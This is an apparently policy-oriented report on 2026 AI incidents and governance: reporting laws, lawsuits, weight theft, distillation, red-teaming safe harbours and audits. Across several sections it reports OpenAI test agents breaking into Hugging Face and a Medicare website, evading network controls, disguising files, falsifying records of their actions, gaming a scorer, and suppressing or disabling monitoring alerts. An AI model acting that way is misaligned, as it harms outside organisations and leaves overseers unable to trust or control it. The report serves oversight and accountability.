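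Documents released in the Australian parliament in November show how long OpenAI took to document the break-in and then report it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Better monitoring might have saved most of the 55 days, but OpenAI could have avoided the 29-day delay just by deciding to send the email sooner.

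OpenAI sent the warning to an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived. It took them until 15 September to confirm the flaw, which they rated low-impact, and take the website down. The prime minister's office first heard about it on 19 September.

The emails also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach of government systems before the government was ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

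On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting another organisation go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Delaying publication while a victim repairs a flaw is reasonable, as in coordinated disclosure, but it protects the victim only if the victim already knows about the break-in. Services Australia did not know until 29 days after OpenAI had documented it.

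The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, and had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may turn up. Kwon said OpenAI would support laws making breach reporting mandatory.

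### What companies must report

Some laws like this already exist, but legislators wrote them with much larger disasters in mind. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version borrows much of SB 53's wording, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, including those that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones). A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused to when it came out in 2025.

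| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; if lives are in imminent danger, 24 hours to a suitable authority |
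| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

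SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The law's deception category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent broke into. Ordinary data-breach laws usually require the organisation holding the data to report a breach, which it cannot do if it has not noticed the intruder. The public may not hear of a report under SB 53, because the state exempts these reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

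### Would the law have covered Hugging Face and Medicare?

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did close to $1 billion of damage. Whether SB 53 applies therefore depends on deception. The agents got round OpenAI's network controls, disguised a file as one that its systems trusted and falsified records of their own actions.

OpenAI could argue that it invited this behaviour by running a hacking test, but the agents' task in ExploitGym was to use a particular flaw in a practice target, not to mislead OpenAI. It has a better argument that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff, though the scorer and the transcripts are part of how OpenAI checks what its models do. The state would then have to show that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack by 700 unsupervised agents on another company's servers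 seems to be strong evidence of that.

OpenAI probably had to report the case to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked the incident to Hugging Face, the deadline was 4 August. A stricter reading would count from 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the package store, which would make the deadline 20 July. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before the 4 August deadline, but it does not count as a report to the state.

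New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report to the new office, by the same reasoning.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack in Europe. If the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had until 25 July to tell the AI Office. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the model behind most of the attack was never put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, was also involved, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exemption for the whole incident. The EU could not fine developers of such models until 2 August.

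The Medicare case was probably not reportable under any of these laws. It caused no injury or large loss, and the agent evaded the website's defences rather than OpenAI's monitoring. It is also unlikely to count as a "serious incident" in the EU, because the model was unreleased and the data it read were aggregate statistics and file names. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report, and the report would have gone to an emergency office in California rather than to Australia.

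The laws therefore probably covered the attack that the victim had already announced, but not the one that its victim didn't know about. A duty to warn the owner of any system an agent enters, whatever the damage, would have helped Services Australia more. Such a duty should also give companies a reason to search their logs. If the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers a break-in, the company has some reason not to look, because it doesn't have to report what it hasn't found.

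SB 53 might apply more clearly to another case at OpenAI. In October the company said it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents deceived OpenAI in doing this, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, the exception for tests would probably not apply, because the agents were already in use.

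### Employees who report

An employee may know about a break-in long before a regulator does. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who uses it.

But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

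If an employee who investigated the alert of 27 June had thought OpenAI should stop the test, SB 53 might not have protected her. Her job would probably have qualified, but she might have struggled to show that agents misusing a package store could lead to 50 deaths. A contractor at a firm like Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, would not qualify. SB 53 also would not protect an employee who went straight to Hugging Face or a journalist.

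California's general whistleblower law helps fill some of these gaps. It protects any employee who reports their employer to a government agency with reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking the law. An employee who learned that the company's AI agents had entered someone else's computers could arguably use it without proving a danger of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law protects workers, including some contractors, who report illegal activity or a substantial danger to the public.

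The EU goes further. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. These protections are of limited help if the AI Act doesn't cover the incident, and the Medicare case shows how easily that can happen.

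### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials soon used older, more general laws against OpenAI. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded more information about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November.

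A watchdog group had already claimed in February that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released a new model, and OpenAI denied it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

Bonta's suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a large number of people. Neither claim requires 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

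The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI's own technical report gives this allegation considerable support. Staff investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests were running again within two days of the second alert. This makes it harder to describe the escape as a complete surprise, though it does not prove that the company knew an attack on an outsider was likely.

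Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the number came from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for reporting misbehaviour. The first point is partly fair, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had incidents too, but it does not address whether OpenAI misled the public or responded too slowly. The state's allegations were unproven when it filed them.

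The state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, would pay $400,000 in total. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to a company of its size.

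The case could also affect what other companies disclose. Much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from its own reports, and punishing a company for incidents it reports gives its competitors a reason to report fewer. A ruling that focused on misleading assurances and slow responses would do less to discourage reporting, because a company could reduce its legal risk by making accurate statements and responding quickly.

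### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, is investigating the industry more widely. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Federal law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices and demand documents and testimony that a company would not publish. The FTC could therefore compare what a company told customers about its tests with its staff's internal messages, which the METR and Redwood investigators had no power to do. An inquiry into several laboratories could also test OpenAI's claim that other laboratories have the same problem.

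The FTC usually keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case, and it can seldom fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Its chairman also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the developers' voluntary promises. That may help the agency learn more about the developers, but it also ties an investigation of them to an administration that wants them to build faster.

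## Can companies protect their models from theft by states?

Companies that took weeks to notice their own agents breaking into other systems might also miss a foreign intelligence service inside their networks. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the whole model, and nobody could take it back. No public proof exists that any state has done this, but no leading company has publicly shown that it could prevent such a theft. Most of what companies and officials disclosed in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model.

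### What a thief gets

Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She estimates that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anyone who copies that file gets the model without needing a research team, months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training it.

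The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying would take about 37 days, giving staff much more time to notice.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and monitoring. The stolen model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that undoing it in a Chinese model with public weights costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. It would presumably be no harder with stolen weights.

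Distillation is much easier than stealing a model's weights. The distiller sends the model many questions, such as difficult programming problems, and trains another model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones. A rival that does it without permission breaks the company's terms of use. The rival still needs its own engineers and computers, and it ends up with a different model. The company can also close the rival's accounts, but it has no similar remedy once its weights have been stolen.

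### The distillation campaigns

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reported that Chinese companies had been distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail, counting about 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic produced the figures itself and decided which exchanges counted as distillation. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic would have learned little by looking at one account at a time.

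By early April the three companies were sharing what they knew through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. On 23 April the White House issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distillation on an "industrial scale". According to NewKerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026), the administration planned to share intelligence with American companies and work out how best to respond. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

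In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had identified. The agencies say they have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

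The distillers used proxies called "transfer stations" to hide their locations, and spread their requests over many accounts and providers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as an account that is active around the clock or a new subscription that reaches its limit almost at once. The developer, the cloud company and the firm that resells access may each see only part of a campaign. The agencies therefore asked all of them to share more intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

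They also suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers worse answers or switch them to a weaker model. This could hurt innocent customers, who wouldn't know why the product had got worse. An independent evaluator running automated tests day and night would show some of the same warning signs, and might as a result publish results for a model that ordinary customers never use. These measures also wouldn't stop a rival that buys other people's conversations with a model from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this problem harder to solve than direct campaigns.

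It is unclear how much distillation helps. The three agencies describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was probably not the main reason the companies were keeping up, since their engineers are inventive and they have other ways to acquire American secrets. The agencies may know things that she didn't. But the number of tokens taken doesn't show how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without those tokens.

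### Has a state already stolen weights?

Some people suspect that theft of weights is already happening. After the November elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it was "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 30 September for data on every known attempt to access their models' weights. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

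There is much better evidence for theft of other secrets. Toner gives three examples:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies.

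Ding's case is the strongest because a court tested the evidence. He put more than a thousand confidential documents in a personal account while building AI companies in China, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. This shows that one employee could take a great deal from a wealthy company with excellent engineers. But none of the three thieves is known to have taken the weights of a leading model, and Toner does not attribute the OpenAI and Mercor attacks to a state.

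The Cipher Brief also cites older thefts of personal data that it blames on hackers linked to the Chinese state, including the security clearance files of more than 20 million federal employees. Such files could help a spy find an engineer who is in debt or open to pressure. These thefts make the theft of model weights more plausible, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

China's rapid progress doesn't settle the matter either. The House committees report that an American developer judged in September that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Stolen weights could explain this, but so could distillation or Zhipu's own research.

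The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. A skilled spy would leave few traces, and a company that found some would have reasons to keep quiet. California's SB 53 requires a company to report a foreign state's theft of its model only if the theft led to death or injury.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging a company's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. The examples in the table are illustrative.

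| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student who tries leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A gang that sends the same fake invoice to thousands of companies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An employee who copies files to a personal account |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | An agency that hacks many technology companies at once |
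| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | An agency that spends years trying to get one model |

A company has to defend every route to the weights, because a thief needs only one. The RAND report identifies 38 routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive helped write the report.

Even the highest security level, SL5, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft standard, says only that such defences "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise it describes as years ahead of what is publicly known. A company can't easily test its defences against a technique that only intelligence agencies have seen, which is one reason to think it needs a government's help. A proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

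The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres that FAR.AI put online, says the companies have not published the security levels they have reached. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a variety of security standards and set different thresholds for adding protection. Customers and officials can learn from these frameworks what each company plans to do, but they can't easily compare the companies.

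The success of the agents that gave themselves administrator powers over OpenAI's package store suggests that an intruder might have got far into the company's systems before anyone stopped it. It does not show that the agents could have copied any weights.

Protecting a model's weights would still leave the methods used to train the model exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that researchers' know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that someone can give part of it away in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to steal it. A company can't confine this know-how to a few well-guarded machines, as it can with weights.

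### What governments can add

Companies control their buildings, their code and who can access the model weights, while governments know more about who is trying to steal the weights. If a foreign agency recruits a technician at a data centre, the company sees only an employee with a valid pass, but an intelligence service that watches the agency may learn the technician's name.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board opened an investigation in November.

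Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share more intelligence with AI companies, let them use its staff-vetting programmes and send its own teams to attack their systems as a foreign agency would. These test attacks seem especially useful, because they could reveal a weakness without revealing how the government knew that foreign agencies would exploit it. Warnings are harder to share, because an agency protecting a source might say only that a company should watch its contractors, which is too vague to act on.

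Vetting also has drawbacks. AI companies employ many foreigners, and the export-control directive on Fable 5 showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. A programme that only Americans could pass would force a company to move some of its best researchers off the most sensitive work or leave them unvetted.

Companies may also use the threat of theft as an excuse to tell the public less. Toner argues that the facts outsiders most need, such as what a model can do in dangerous fields and why its developer thinks the safeguards are good enough, hardly overlap with the secrets a rival would want to steal. She is largely right, though a detailed account of a safeguard might help someone get round it. A company could give those details to the government or an auditor in confidence.

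### Should security be compulsory?

The main argument for a common security standard is that a state that wants a frontier model can steal one from whichever company has the weakest security. Suppose four companies have similar models. Three each have a 5% chance of having theirs stolen in a given year, and the fourth has a 40% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 49%. If the three careful companies cut their risk to 1% each, that chance falls only to 42%. If the fourth company cuts its risk to 5% instead, the chance falls to 19%.

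To find out how such a standard might work, Mitch and colleagues studied existing American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They say they examined seven sets of rules, though their own list has eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and computer security in early 2025, then compared four options:

| Option | Who would have to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
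|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

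These ratings are the researchers' judgements. The researchers had too little public data to establish which existing rules had produced the best security. They also spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

Older industries offer some useful warnings. Electricity companies ran a voluntary system for years, but some members did not fully follow it, and in 2005 Congress made the rules enforceable. But passing a law was not always enough. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose sharply. Cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update. In the payment card industry, some scanners that checked companies' systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates.

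Only the first option seems likely to protect models from states, because voluntary schemes have to keep their demands low enough for companies to join. But that option would need far more inspectors and technical staff than CAISSI can afford on its present budget.

Mitch and colleagues worry that strict rules would favour rich companies, slow research and help competitors in countries without similar rules, such as China. Firms with fewer than 50 employees already complain that security requirements keep them out of defence work, since many have no security staff and must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training. But the compulsory option would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so most small AI firms would be exempt. The hardest case would be a young company about to train its first frontier model. The government could offer it free advice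 and security tests, as it already offers small defence contractors free counselling and training. Lowering the standard instead would make the company's model easier to steal.

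## Can independent researchers and auditors check what companies say?

A compulsory security standard would do little good unless outsiders could check that companies followed it. Several groups already try to check companies' claims, including university researchers, non-profit evaluators and, since autumn 2026, small teams working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. How much they can verify depends mainly on what a company lets them see.

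### What each level of access can reveal

Anyone with an account can test a released model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two early 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek models that METR ran without the company's involvement. Such a test can prove that a jailbreak works, because other people can repeat it, but it can't show what the model could do without its safeguards.

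Independent evaluators, like government testers, can test a model with fewer safeguards only if the company gives them access to such a version. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered subjects including hacking, deception and attempts to escape oversight. But evaluators have to trust that the company will release the version they tested, and they may not control what the public learns. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

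Neither kind of test can show how a company behaves. An outsider needs training data, monitoring records and conversations with employees to learn whether staff ignored an alert or whether training rewarded a model for cheating. For example, most of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a model that no customer could use, so even a very thorough test of OpenAI's public products would have missed most of the danger.

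### Protecting researchers who test without an invitation

The legal risk that deters researchers from reporting flaws is a particular problem for those who test models. Companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round safeguards, but researchers have to make such attempts to find jailbreaks. A company might sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks.

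In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also agree not to suspend their accounts for this work. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue could still interrupt a study by suspending an account.

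The technical promise is harder to keep, since a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompts. A filter has to block or allow them at once, without the time a court has to establish whether someone acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Outside vetting would also make it harder for a company to favour researchers it likes. But a talented amateur may have nobody to vouch for her, and amateurs find many flaws.

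In one published version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promises researchers fairly broad legal protection. If they follow the rules, OpenAI treats their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, agrees not to bring a copyright claim and waives any terms of service that conflict with the research. In return, they must test only the systems that OpenAI allows and keep the details secret until its security team approves publication. The company aims to give approval within 90 days but does not commit to a deadline. Researchers who threaten to publish lose the protection, so to keep it they must give up the pressure that makes deadlines effective in coordinated disclosure.

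The policy also seems better suited to ordinary software flaws than to model flaws. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. It has since paid for some jailbreaks, on narrower terms. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about dangerous biology. Only approved applicants could take part, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

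The following month, OpenAI ran a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in two models whose weights anyone could download. Participants didn't need an account, so OpenAI could not cut off their access to the models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the contest but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. A bounty pays people to answer the company's questions but doesn't support researchers who have different ones. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks pays nothing but lets researchers publish their findings and warn other developers.

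Governments have done less to help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety research from the rule against bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought the obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms rather than the rule. That reasoning supports the case for a technical safe harbour. The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to sue evaluators who follow the code's conditions.

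### A standard report for model flaws

Safe harbours protect the researcher but don't get her report to everyone who needs it. A jailbreak she finds in one company's model may also work on models from two other companies, and on a tutoring app that a fourth company built on one of these models. She might have to work out four sets of rules and write four reports, and some of the companies may have no way to receive one.

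*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would record the affected systems and versions, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do. The paper also calls for developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just security flaws, and to protect the people who send them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company that needed it, much as CERT/CC does for ordinary software.

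The Frontier Model Forum's channel does some of this, but only among its members. A centre open to everyone would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, so it would need better security than most research groups have. It would also have to decide when to publish a flaw that one company fixes in a week and another can't fix at all. The standard form is much easier to adopt, and even without a centre it would save companies time in reproducing reported flaws.

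### What a frontier AI audit would check

Auditors start with a company's claims and ask for evidence, whereas outside researchers choose their own subjects and may never examine those claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits could work for companies that build frontier models. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

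Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. The company may have a riskier model in its laboratory, switch off a filter the week after the audit, or guard its public service well while leaving the weights on a poorly protected server. For the same reason, they think an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when something important changes.

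They grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; written statements; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides |
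| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; records of computer use and past incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; results chosen to look good | Secret systems; skilful fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
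| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Suppose a company claims that it tested a model for hacking skills before release and would have stopped the release if the model had done too well. An AAL-1 auditor would run some of her own tests and largely accept the company's account of the release decision. At AAL-2, she would also repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the record of the decision and ask the people involved whether it was accurate. At AAL-3, she would have been present when the company made the decision.

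In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with the methods then available. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would add only 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Companies may care more about what auditors could leak or publish.

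Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in its success. However, the low grade they give existing practice doesn't reflect well on their employers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise, saying evaluators would get "employee-like access". The two companies have kept these promises in quite different ways.

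Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access and time | Publication |
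|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | A limited review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential details to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
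| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | Checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI removes confidential information first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; selected models and documents | No public results on models used only inside the company |
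| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI agreed the subject of each assessment in advance. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a serious omission, because the main questions about the Hugging Face attack concerned staff who saw alerts and let the tests continue.

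Employees could help with such questions, but Apollo may speak freely only to those OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the four assessors can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to meet more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams.

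Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo might find proof in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

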